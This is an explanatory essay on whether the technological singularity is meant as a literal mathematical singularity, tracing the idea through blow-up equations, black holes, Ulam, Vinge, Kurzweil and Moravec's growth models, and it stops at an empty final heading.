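# Is the technological singularity meant as a literal mathematical singularity?

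## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technological change, driven in most versions by machines more intelligent than people, becomes so fast or so deep that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide audience with a 2005 book. The word is borrowed from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined or goes to infinity, and from physics, where it means a breakdown of spacetime. Critics have often objected that computers, economies and populations cannot become infinite. Whether this objection applies depends on what the people who borrowed the word meant by it, and even within mathematics it has more than one meaning.

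### Poles and essential singularities

Take the function 1/x and let x shrink towards zero. At x = 0.1 the function equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and whatever number one names, 1/x passes it somewhere nearer to zero. At zero itself the function has no value. A point of this kind is a pole: the size of the function tends to infinity as x approaches the point, from whichever side. (Only the size counts. From the left, 1/x heads for minus infinity.)

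A function can be undefined at a point without having a pole there. For example, sin(x)/x is undefined at zero but approaches 1 nearby, so defining its value at zero as 1 removes the singularity. *Isolated singularities* (Campesato, 2020), a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, classifies such points by how the function behaves near them. The singularity is removable if the function stays bounded, a pole if its absolute value tends to infinity, and essential if neither happens.

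The standard example of an essential singularity is exp(1/z) at z = 0, where exp(1/z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power 1/z. On the ordinary number line, the function is about 22,000 at 0.1 and grows without limit as z approaches zero from that side. At −0.1 it is about 0.00005, and it shrinks to zero as z approaches from that side, which is how the textbook *A First Course in Complex Analysis* shows that the point cannot be a pole. But z may also be a complex number, a point on a plane, so it can approach zero from any direction. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College (2019) show that at distance r from zero, in a direction that makes an angle θ with the positive axis, the size of exp(1/z) is exp(cos θ / r). As r shrinks, this size grows without limit along any direction in the right half of the plane, shrinks to zero along any direction in the left half, and stays exactly 1 on the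 vertical line between them, where the function's direction rotates faster and faster.

Campesato notes that exp(1/z) equals any non-zero number w at the points z = 1/(Log w + 2πin), one for every whole number n. For w = 5, n = 1 gives a point about 0.15 from zero, and n = 1,000 gives one about 0.00016 away. The function therefore takes the value 5 infinitely often in any disc around zero, however small. The same is true of every other value except zero, which it never takes. Émile Picard proved that near any essential singularity, a function takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

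Near an essential singularity, a function behaves wildly and approaches no single limit, finite or infinite. It grows to infinity along only some of the paths toward the point. This matters for the history of the term because Stanislaw Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity" when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technology.

### Growth that becomes infinite at a date

Claims about technology concern quantities that change over time, so the relevant kind of singularity is one where a quantity goes to infinity at a particular date. *Blow-up*, Goodman's (2026) notes for a differential equations course at New York University, says that a solution x(t) blows up if there is a finite time T such that x(t) exists at every moment before T and tends to plus or minus infinity as t approaches T. This is also called a "finite-time singularity".

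Two equations show how blow-up differs from merely fast growth. In dx/dt = x, the growth rate equals the current size, while in dx/dt = x² it equals its square. If x = 1 at time 0 in both, they initially grow at the same rate. The solution of dx/dt = x is exp(t), and the solution of dx/dt = x² is 1/(1 − t).

| Time t | Size under dx/dt = x | Size under dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
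| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |

At t = 1 the exponential passes through 2.718 without incident, and 1/(1 − t) has a pole.

Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time because its doubling time is constant, about 0.69 time units for dx/dt = x. A quantity would have to double infinitely many times to become infinite, and that takes forever if every doubling takes equally long. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year exceeds a trillion trillion after 80 years, but it is still finite, and the next doubling still takes a full year. The solution of dx/dt = x², however, goes from 1 to 2 in half a time unit, from 2 to 4 in a quarter and from 4 to 8 in an eighth, so it doubles infinitely many times before t = 1.

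Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a blow-up. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date, even though it eventually overtakes every exponential. Growth that does this is called super-exponential, and it may or may not blow up. Hyperbolic growth, in which the quantity is proportional to a positive power of 1/(T − t), always blows up at date T. Its simplest case is the curve 1/(1 − t).

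Logistic growth starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. Starting at 1 with a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic version of dx/dt = x reaches 2.71 at t = 1, and the exponential reaches 2.72. By t = 10, the logistic curve has flattened out at about 957, while the exponential has passed 22,000.

Whether a solution blows up can depend as much on its starting value as on the equation. Goodman shows that if dx/dt = x² starts at −1/2, the solution rises towards zero and never blows up. In one of his exercises, dx/dt = x² − x, solutions that start above 1 blow up, while those that start between 0 and 1 decay towards zero. Cook's *Blow up in finite time* (2024) gives a general test for blow-up, the convergence of a single integral.

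At t = 2, which is after T, the formula 1/(1 − t) gives −1. This cannot be a value of the solution, because x never decreases when dx/dt = x². Goodman uses a similar mistake to show that the formula stops being the solution at T, however sensible its later values look. Cook warns that a numerical method will also return a finite but meaningless answer if it is used to compute the solution at a time past the blow-up.

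Goodman argues that the physical quantity x represents cannot literally become infinite, so the equation must have become inaccurate at some time before T. On this reading, T is a date by which the model must already have failed, but we cannot infer from it how large x has grown by then or what x does next.

### The centre and the edge of a black hole

The other source of the metaphor is the black hole, which has a singularity at its centre and an event horizon around it. The singularity and the horizon are easy to confuse, and writers on technology have drawn on both.

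The event horizon is the surface from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape, so events inside it can't be seen from outside or affect anything there. Lumen Learning's astronomy chapter *Black Holes* gives its distance from the centre as about 3 kilometres for a black hole with the mass of the Sun. The horizon is not a physical barrier, and an astronaut falling through it would find his own clock running at its normal rate. If he sends a signal every second, a distant observer receives the signals at intervals that lengthen without limit as he nears the horizon, where he appears to freeze. The crossing therefore takes a finite time by the astronaut's clock but an infinite time by the observer's. An infinity like this, which comes from the scale chosen and disappears on another reasonable scale, is a coordinate singularity.

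Textbooks describe the centre of a black hole as a point of zero volume and infinite density, where the known laws of physics break down, though Lumen Learning adds that physicists do not yet know whether such points actually occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), in the revision by Curiel, Visser and Doboszewski (2025), gives a more careful account. Under the most widely accepted definition, a spacetime is singular, roughly, if it cannot be extended any further and still contains a path that stops after a finite length, so that a traveller following it could go no further. This definition does not mention infinite density or any other infinite quantity. Curvature does grow without limit near the centre of a standard black hole and near the Big Bang, but no form of badly behaved curvature that anyone has managed to define is either necessary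 or sufficient for such a path to exist.

The Big Bang also shows how the choice of time scale can make something look like an event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no event occurred at cosmic time zero, which is only a label that looks like a moment. If cosmologists dated epochs by the logarithm of cosmic time, that label would be at minus infinity, and nobody would be tempted to think of it as an event.

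Many physicists think that when general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts singularities, it is being applied beyond the range where it holds. Others accept the prediction as a surprising but consistent account of what the universe contains. A physicist can therefore use "singularity" to mean that the theory no longer holds, without believing that anything in nature has infinite density.

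A singularity does not automatically come with an event horizon. Roger Penrose's 1965 theorem, the classic proof that incomplete paths must exist under certain conditions, does not involve a horizon. Someone who says that nobody can see past the technological singularity is describing a horizon rather than a singularity.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument at the centre of most accounts of the technological singularity does not need any of this mathematics. The British statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded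 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it because none of its steps specifies a date.

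Good's premises do not determine a growth curve. They give a series of machines, each better than the last, but leave open how much better each one is and how long it takes to build. Suppose we could score the machines' ability. Scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would rise with every generation and never reach 2. If the score instead doubled once a year, it would grow exponentially but remain finite at every date. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the score would grow without bound within a finite time. Good's paragraph is compatible with all three cases and mentions no infinite quantity. His conclusion that people end up far behind requires only a finite gap.

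### Four things the word could assert

Someone who announces a singularity in technology might, then, be asserting any of the following.

1. An infinite value. Some quantity, such as computing power or population, exceeds every finite number before a definite date, as 1/(1 − t) does before t = 1.
2. An infinite rate. Something happens infinitely often or infinitely fast, whatever it adds up to. An idealised ball that keeps the same fraction of its energy at each bounce makes infinitely many bounces in a finite time, and it never rises above the height from which it fell.
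3. The failure of a model. An equation or a trend that described the past stops describing what happens.
4. A limit on prediction. Beyond some point, present knowledge gives no basis for a forecast.

A quantity that blows up must also grow at an unbounded rate, but the ball shows that a rate can be unbounded without the quantity blowing up. A model can fail without any quantity becoming infinite, as an exponential forecast does when the real curve turns out to be logistic. Unpredictability and infinity can also occur separately. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year, though every quantity in the atmosphere will be finite and the laws of physics will hold. The curve 1/(1 − t) is exactly predictable at every moment before it blows up.

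Read literally, a "singularity" is the claim that a stated quantity in the world will actually become infinite at a finite date. The quantity could be a total, such as computing power, or a rate, such as new designs per year. An author who writes an equation with a pole in it has not, by that alone, made this claim.

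## From von Neumann and Ulam to Vinge: a limit on prediction

### One sentence in a memoir

Vinge traced the word back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam, a friend of von Neumann for 25 years, recalled that one of their conversations "centered on the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in the way people live. He wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

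That is weak evidence for attributing any theory to von Neumann. Ulam does not date the conversation or say which of them chose the word "singularity". He puts quotation marks around the preceding remark, in which von Neumann worries that people may lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, but not around the sentence about the singularity. That sentence is a paraphrase, and von Neumann died before it was published, so he could not correct it.

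Ulam also wrote the memoir quickly. In December 1957 he sent a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, explaining that he had rushed to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The draft is included in the letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), in *Ulam Obituary*, a file in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Some wording changed before publication. For example, "analytic prolongation" in the draft became "analytic continuation", the more usual English term, in the printed memoir. The singularity sentence is the same in both.

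Ulam claims less in this sentence than later writers have read into it. He writes that acceleration "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, which leaves open whether there is one. He names no quantity that grows, let alone one that becomes infinite. He also writes that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue, which allows for human affairs of some other kind afterwards.

### Did they mean "essential" technically?

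Both men knew what an essential singularity is in complex analysis. If they meant the term strictly, they were not saying that technology would go to infinity, as a function does at a pole. Along the real number line, which is how we would represent time, a function may not become large near an essential singularity. For example, sin(1/t) has an essential singularity at t = 0. It stays between −1 and 1 for every nonzero real t, but it swings faster and faster as t approaches zero. It makes about 14 full swings between t = −0.1 and t = −0.01, and about 143 in the much shorter stretch from −0.01 to −0.001.

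A quantity like that would suit a conversation about acceleration fairly well, but it fits poorly in other ways. An essential singularity is a single isolated point, and sin(1/t) continues after t = 0, whereas Ulam's sentence describes something that could not continue. The technical term also applies to a function, and Ulam doesn't give one.

On a looser reading, "essential" may simply mean fundamental. Or the two men may have been applying mathematical language to history, using "essential" as the opposite of "removable", for a break that nobody can define away. Ulam gives this second reading some support on the next page, where he recalls von Neumann's often ironical comments on historical and social events "with a mathematician's formulation". He then describes von Neumann's forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region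 where it is already known. Ulam doesn't connect this remark to the singularity, so it would be an inference to say that the singularity was where von Neumann expected such extrapolation to fail. Nothing in the text settles whether either man meant "essential" technically.

### Von Neumann's own essay

Von Neumann was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can We Survive Technology* (1955) for *Fortune* magazine. He argued that technology was heading for a crisis because the Earth is finite. Since the eighteenth century, he thought, industrial societies had eased the tensions that new technology caused by spreading over more territory and forming larger political units, but now they were running out of room. He called this an "absolute limitation" and specified that it applied to expansion as a safety factor, not to technological progress itself.

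Von Neumann argued that faster machines, transport and communications had mostly not made things happen in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. People had instead carried out larger operations in the same time. He believed that the size of the Earth limited this expansion and that the world was at or near the limit. In a later passage, which the web post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, he added that a wider area of operations could no longer absorb further acceleration. He wrote that the globe was "dangerously small" for the "explosiveness" that people would be able to contrive by 1980.

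So the trouble begins when the effects of technology reach the scale of the planet. That scale is large but finite, and the argument does not need any quantity to be infinite.

The essay does contain a limit on prediction. Von Neumann wrote that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis would end, or what would follow it, and he thought it presumptuous to answer firmly whether war would come before 1980. He declined to forecast the political result but was much more confident about the machines. He expected, for example, that a decade of large-scale industrial effort would greatly improve the economics of nuclear reactors. The essay's view is close to what Ulam remembered, an accelerating technology and an order of human affairs that cannot last. The similarity makes a figurative reading of "singularity" more plausible, but it can't prove what von Neumann meant in an undated conversation.

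### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University while writing science fiction. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

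The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the key passage, in which Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. History will then have reached "a kind of singularity", a change as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and he expects that people will no longer be able to understand the world that follows. He says that science fiction writers like himself can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

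Vinge's image combines two parts of a black hole. He names the centre but uses it to convey that nobody can see in, which is an effect of the event horizon. He does not mention infinite density or curvature, which would have suggested an infinite quantity. In this passage, understanding and extrapolation fail because of a difference in intelligence, and he does not mention a growth rate.

Vinge's fiction has more to do with speed. In the stories he collected as *Across Realtime*, most of humanity has vanished while the characters were sealed off from time. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, recounts how the survivors reconstruct the last years before the disappearance. Innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, and the record stops there. If the intervals kept shrinking this way, infinitely many innovations could fit into a finite time, so this is the nearest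 Vinge's early work comes to a mathematical blow-up. But the characters define the Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down", one that calls for new models beyond human intelligence. They do not claim that anything became infinite, and they cannot find out without the missing record.

Brand reports that in the afterword to these stories, which he dates to 1985, Vinge said he expected the Singularity, until then a plot device, to happen in reality within his readers' lifetimes. The novelist Jo Walton recalled in Reactor (2008) that she was astonished to find, at the end of *Marooned in Realtime*, the 1986 novel in the series, that Vinge claimed to believe in the Singularity. She had thought it was a good idea for a story, in which progress spirals so fast that something incomprehensible happens.

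Vinge traces the idea to a failed extrapolation. *True Names...And Other Dangers* (Leggiere, 1998) quotes a passage from his 1987 collection in which he says he tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He adds that the same problem arises whenever we consider creating intelligences greater than our own.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge gave the fullest statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He returns to his fellow science-fiction writers, who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it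 in the near future.

Vinge expects very fast change. He writes of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but exponential growth is finite at every date. He says that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Taken at face value, that is a speed-up of 10,000 times, which is also finite. He also suggests that progress might produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". An endless series of such steps would finish by a finite date only if the steps shortened quickly enough, and he gives no figures for how quickly they would shorten.

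He also likens the approaching Singularity to a shock in a compressible fluid flow. In the idealised equations for a gas, pressure and density jump across a shock from one finite value to another, so their rate of change is infinite there even though both quantities stay finite. A single simile is weak evidence, but it does show that a mathematician can naturally speak of a singular event without supposing that any quantity has become infinite.

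Vinge's dates also suggest that he does not mean a literal mathematical singularity. In a model that has one, the date is the point where the fitted curve diverges. Vinge instead uses the hardware trend to estimate when computers might be powerful enough to support a mind that exceeds ours. He says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and Vinge (2010) kept to that schedule. He is forecasting when a threshold will be crossed, and any steadily rising curve could reach it, including one that later levels off.

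Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence and writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", although Ulam was paraphrasing, so the sentence cannot establish that von Neumann used the word. Vinge adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Vinge considers superhumanity essential, and writes that without it people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was more generous in a 2001 interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, granting that von Neumann's unknowable future was much like his own. He said the difference was the cause, since in his version technology creates something smarter than people.

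This change of cause removes the limit on speed that von Neumann had described. Human reaction times keep a process at a human pace only while people carry it out, and Vinge's new minds would run their own simulations and make their own inventions much faster than we can.

Vinge is more interested in the quality of a mind than in its speed. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He thinks most speculation about superintelligence rests on the weak version, but that the strong version is the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

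### How Vinge explained the word later

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for that conference, Vinge (2005) lists his reasons for choosing the word "singularity". By analogy with mathematics, it is a place where "some regularity property is lost", and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". By analogy with physics, it is a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is harder to know or predict than what came before. He also jokingly calls it the "apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

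The mathematical half of this is standard. The absolute value of x, for example, is finite everywhere but not smooth at zero, where the slope of its graph jumps from −1 to 1. "Not necessarily" leaves an infinity possible, but the definition doesn't require one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who later wrote equations for Vinge's idea, also said that Vinge had meant no actual infinity. In the same notes, Vinge lists a paper by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on a finite-time singularity in world population, and remarks that it arrives at strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

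Vinge was less consistent about how unpredictable the future becomes. According to Elon University, he told *Wired* magazine in 1995 that he chose the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people before it, and said that his mathematical training gave him no special authority. But in the 2005 notes he described it only as "less knowable/predictable than before". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that later events would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The claim that the future is completely unknowable is hard to reconcile with his 1993 essay, in which he predicted that minds after the Singularity will communicate at very high bandwidth and will be able to copy and merge parts of themselves.

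*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records a mailing-list debate in which Vinge was pressed on what the limit on prediction meant and how strong it was. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. The economist Robin Hanson, who had wanted a definite claim about growth that he could test, gave up. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. Hanson meant this as a complaint, and it is a fair one if a singularity is supposed to be an economic forecast. It is also good evidence against the literal reading, which requires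 an infinite growth rate, because Vinge's concept doesn't include any growth rate.

Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned how much about our successors would be unknowable, even if we understand them no better than insects understand us, as people often say. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches thrive around us. They have no idea what we are thinking, but their behaviour suits ours well enough for their own purposes. Perhaps people could predict superhuman minds in the same limited way. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, and it favours Vinge's comparative wording over his absolute one.

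Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the Singularity is only a horizon, which recedes as people approach it and become more capable. Vinge agreed that anyone who became more than human would see it that way. He kept the word "Singularity" partly because he expected a change as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human being. He also doubted that someone who went through the change would still be the same person. It would be odd, for example, to say that a four-celled embryo that developed into a child had merely reached a new horizon.

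### Unpredictability without fast growth

If the Singularity is a limit on prediction, it may not require anything to grow quickly. Vinge used the term for both a "hard takeoff", in which the transition might take less than 100 hours, and a "soft takeoff", which would take years and might leave people disagreeing about when it began and ended.

In the mailing-list debate of Finney and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, separated unknowability from speed. He asked his opponents whether they would accept that in a million or a billion years the world would look to us as if it had gone through a Singularity, "in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". Damien Sullivan made the point with a nearer example. Human beings might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities that no novelist could write about, while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

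Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year for two centuries while machines slowly overtake people in one field after another. The economy ends up about 52 times its original size, which is modest by the standards of this subject. If Vinge is right about greater minds, someone at the start still could not describe life at the end, though someone in year 190 might make a decent forecast for year 200. On this view there is a horizon whether change is fast or slow, but the speed affects how near it is and whether people have time to keep pushing it back by revising their models.

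This sense may be too broad. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. By the end of 1918, technology had grown exponentially but unpredictably, even geniuses had been unable to extrapolate far ahead, and human life had changed profoundly. Vinge could reply that no superhuman minds were involved, but then those minds would be what distinguishes his Singularity, since failures of prediction also accompanied earlier upheavals.

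## Kurzweil's finite curve and his exchange with Moravec

Ray Kurzweil's concept of the singularity, unlike Vinge's, depends on a growth curve. Kurzweil extends trend lines, above all the amount of computing that a dollar buys, to the middle of this century. A trend line can have a pole, a point at which it goes to infinity, so the literal reading is a more serious possibility for him than for Vinge. He has rejected that reading repeatedly since 2001. But he also had to choose an equation, and he discussed the candidates with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Some of these equations reach infinity at a definite date and others never do, and a tiny change in the assumptions is enough to turn one kind into the other.

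### A break only for people who stay as they are

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calls the Singularity the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", in which technology appears to be growing at infinite speed. He then writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates remain finite, though extraordinarily large. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) repeats the passage almost word for word. Kurzweil also says in the book that the changes will appear to "rupture the fabric of human history", but only from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". He expects people to merge with their technology, and those who did would speed up with it and presumably see no break.

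Kurzweil's own figures imply finite growth. He thinks the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, which would make the rate in 2045, his date for the Singularity, about 23 times the rate in 2000. In the 2001 essay, he also fits a formula to data on twentieth-century computers, in which the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). This formula implies a doubling time of about 4 years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 8 months in 2045 and 4 months in 2099. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and nothing special happens to the curve in 2045.

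The phrase "nearly vertical phase" is misleading, because an exponential curve has no such phase. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and we draw its graph so that today's value just fits on the page. The last seven years will take up more than 99 per cent of the height, whichever year we draw it in. Replying to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) concedes that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argues that its consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million nodes, which affected everyone. His Singularity is therefore a level that the curve reaches, much like Vinge's threshold.

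### Horizons, milestones and other universes

In the same reply, Kurzweil says that the metaphor was never "a point of infinity". He has in mind a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite, and he concludes that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". This slightly simplifies his earlier account. In the 2005 book he introduced the word through the function 1/x and the infinitely dense centre of a black hole, although he added that the forces are finite anywhere one could measure them. He also thinks more can be known about what lies beyond the horizon than Vinge does in his strongest statements. Kurzweil thinks people can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, just as physicists reason about the inside of black holes without having been there.

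Kelly had cited an extension of one of Kurzweil's charts, *Countdown to Singularity*, which plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows years before the present and the other shows years until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales, and the points lie close to a straight line. By Kurzweil's count, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first cells, and fourteen between the personal computer and the Web. Each gap is roughly half the time that then remained until the book came out. If every gap were half the remaining time, infinitely many milestones would have to occur before 2005. Kurzweil calls the extension "utterly invalid", arguing that a straight line can be extended only when the time axis is linear. He is right to reject it, because the infinity would fall on whatever date the chart's maker had labelled "the present".

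Kurzweil comes closest to a literal infinity in the book's *Epilogue* (2005). He first writes that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute", and estimates that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, or perhaps 10^120 on some theories. He then speculates that a future civilization might create and colonize other universes. If it did, its intelligence would "ultimately be capable of exceeding any specific finite level", which he says is also true of singularities in mathematical functions.

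The comparison is loose, because a quantity that blows up passes every finite level before a definite date, and Kurzweil gives no date for the other universes. He allows that the world might not be finite, but he then describes endless growth rather than a blow-up.

Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) writes, "I use the term as a metaphor", and explains that he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He says the metaphor captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift "with our current level of intelligence". This leaves little doubt about what he means by the word, but his equations need more discussion because he had to give reasons for preferring a finite one.

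### Moravec's first equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works out what happens to computing power when computers help improve computers. He writes W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and chooses units that remove the constants. Each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed, so V = exp(W). For example, a better sorting algorithm might halve the work and a better circuit design might double the number of components that fit in a given space, so a machine with both improvements would be four times as good.

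Suppose first that a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace without help from machines. Then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t). This is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power.

If computers do all the work, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V = exp(W). The solution is V = −1/t, for negative t. The speed rises from 0.01 at t = −100 to 1 at t = −1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it goes to infinity at t = 0. Moravec calls this a "glorious singularity".

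He considers a mixture most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V, and V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). V also becomes infinite at t = 0, but for most of its history it is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. At t = −5 it is less than 1 per cent above the plain exponential. If computing power doubles every two years, one unit of time is about 2.9 years, so someone making measurements fourteen years before the infinity would see nothing unusual.

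The weakest step may be the one from computing power to knowledge. In a message that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney, who had recently presented similar mathematics, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating so many computers and people would get harder. His objection was to an assumption about research, and it would apply equally if the solution were finite.

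Moravec thought the other assumption, V = exp(W), was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. He tried weaker versions. The singularity remained with V = exp(√W), and also when he replaced the square root with a fourth root. Growth became an ordinary exponential only when he weakened the assumption to V = W.

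He also tried V = W², assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With people contributing at a steady pace as before, this gives W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. The boundary between finite and infinite growth therefore had to lie between V = W and V = W², where he had expected well-behaved solutions. In 1999 he could not solve the equations for that range.

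### An exponent slightly above 1

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found solutions for this region. He replaced the two variables with a single quantity x, which starts at 1, and wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent barely above 1. The equation

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

has the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1 and puts the infinity at t = 1. An exponent of 1.1 puts it at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. As the exponent approaches 1, the infinity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1 and the solution becomes exp(t).

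The table compares the solution for n = 10 with the plain exponential and, in the last column, a curve that Moravec also worked out and Kurzweil came to prefer. All three start at 1 with the same growth rate.

| Time t | exp(t) | (10/(10 − t))^10 | exp(e^t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.106 | 1.111 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 5.57 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10^10 | about 10^3,519 |
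| 9.9 | 19,930 | 10^20 | about 10^8,655 |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | about 10^9,566 |

At t = 1 the curve that will become infinite is only about 5 per cent above the exponential. The two stay close because the growth rate of the middle curve is x^0.1, which hardly changes while x doubles or triples. For the rate to double, x has to grow 1,024-fold. Records of computer prices scatter by far more than 5 per cent. A larger n makes the gap at t = 1 even smaller, about half a per cent with n = 100.

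Historical data can therefore never rule out this kind of blow-up. An exponent slightly above 1 will fit the data as well as an exponential does, provided its infinity is far enough off. For the same reason, the data can show that the exponent is above 1 only if they cover enough growth for the difference to be visible. Anyone who chooses between the two on early data is relying on theory.

### Squaring the logarithm

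Moravec next looked for growth faster than exponential that nonetheless stays finite. He tried

dx/dt = x(1 + log x),

where log is the natural logarithm. The solution is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It is finite at every date, and yet, as the table shows, it is vastly larger than the curve that blows up at t = 10 for almost all of the time before then. The blow-up curve overtakes it only when less than 10^−955 of a time unit remains. So whether a curve has a singularity says very little about how large it is at any particular date. Someone who had to live through one of these curves would have more to fear from the finite one.

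Squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. The solution of dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² is exp(t/(1 − t)), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Substituting y = 1 + log x shows why. Since dy/dt is the relative growth rate of x, (dx/dt)/x, the original equation becomes dy/dt = y, which gives exponential growth, while the squared version becomes dy/dt = y², which reaches infinity in finite time. Any exponent above 1 on the logarithmic factor also produces a singularity, so the boundary that Moravec had found for powers of x reappears for powers of the logarithm.

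Moravec then multiplied by another factor, 1 + log(1 + log x). This gave a triple exponential, which was still finite, but raising the new factor to any power above 1 again produced a blow-up. A further factor gave a quadruple exponential. He wondered what would happen if one kept adding factors forever, and imagined a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". No such function exists, because for any x above 1, the factors approach 1 so slowly (the kth is roughly 1 + 2/k) that their product grows without limit. One can get as close as one likes to the border between finite and infinite growth, but this sequence has no last finite case.

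### Why Kurzweil preferred the finite equation

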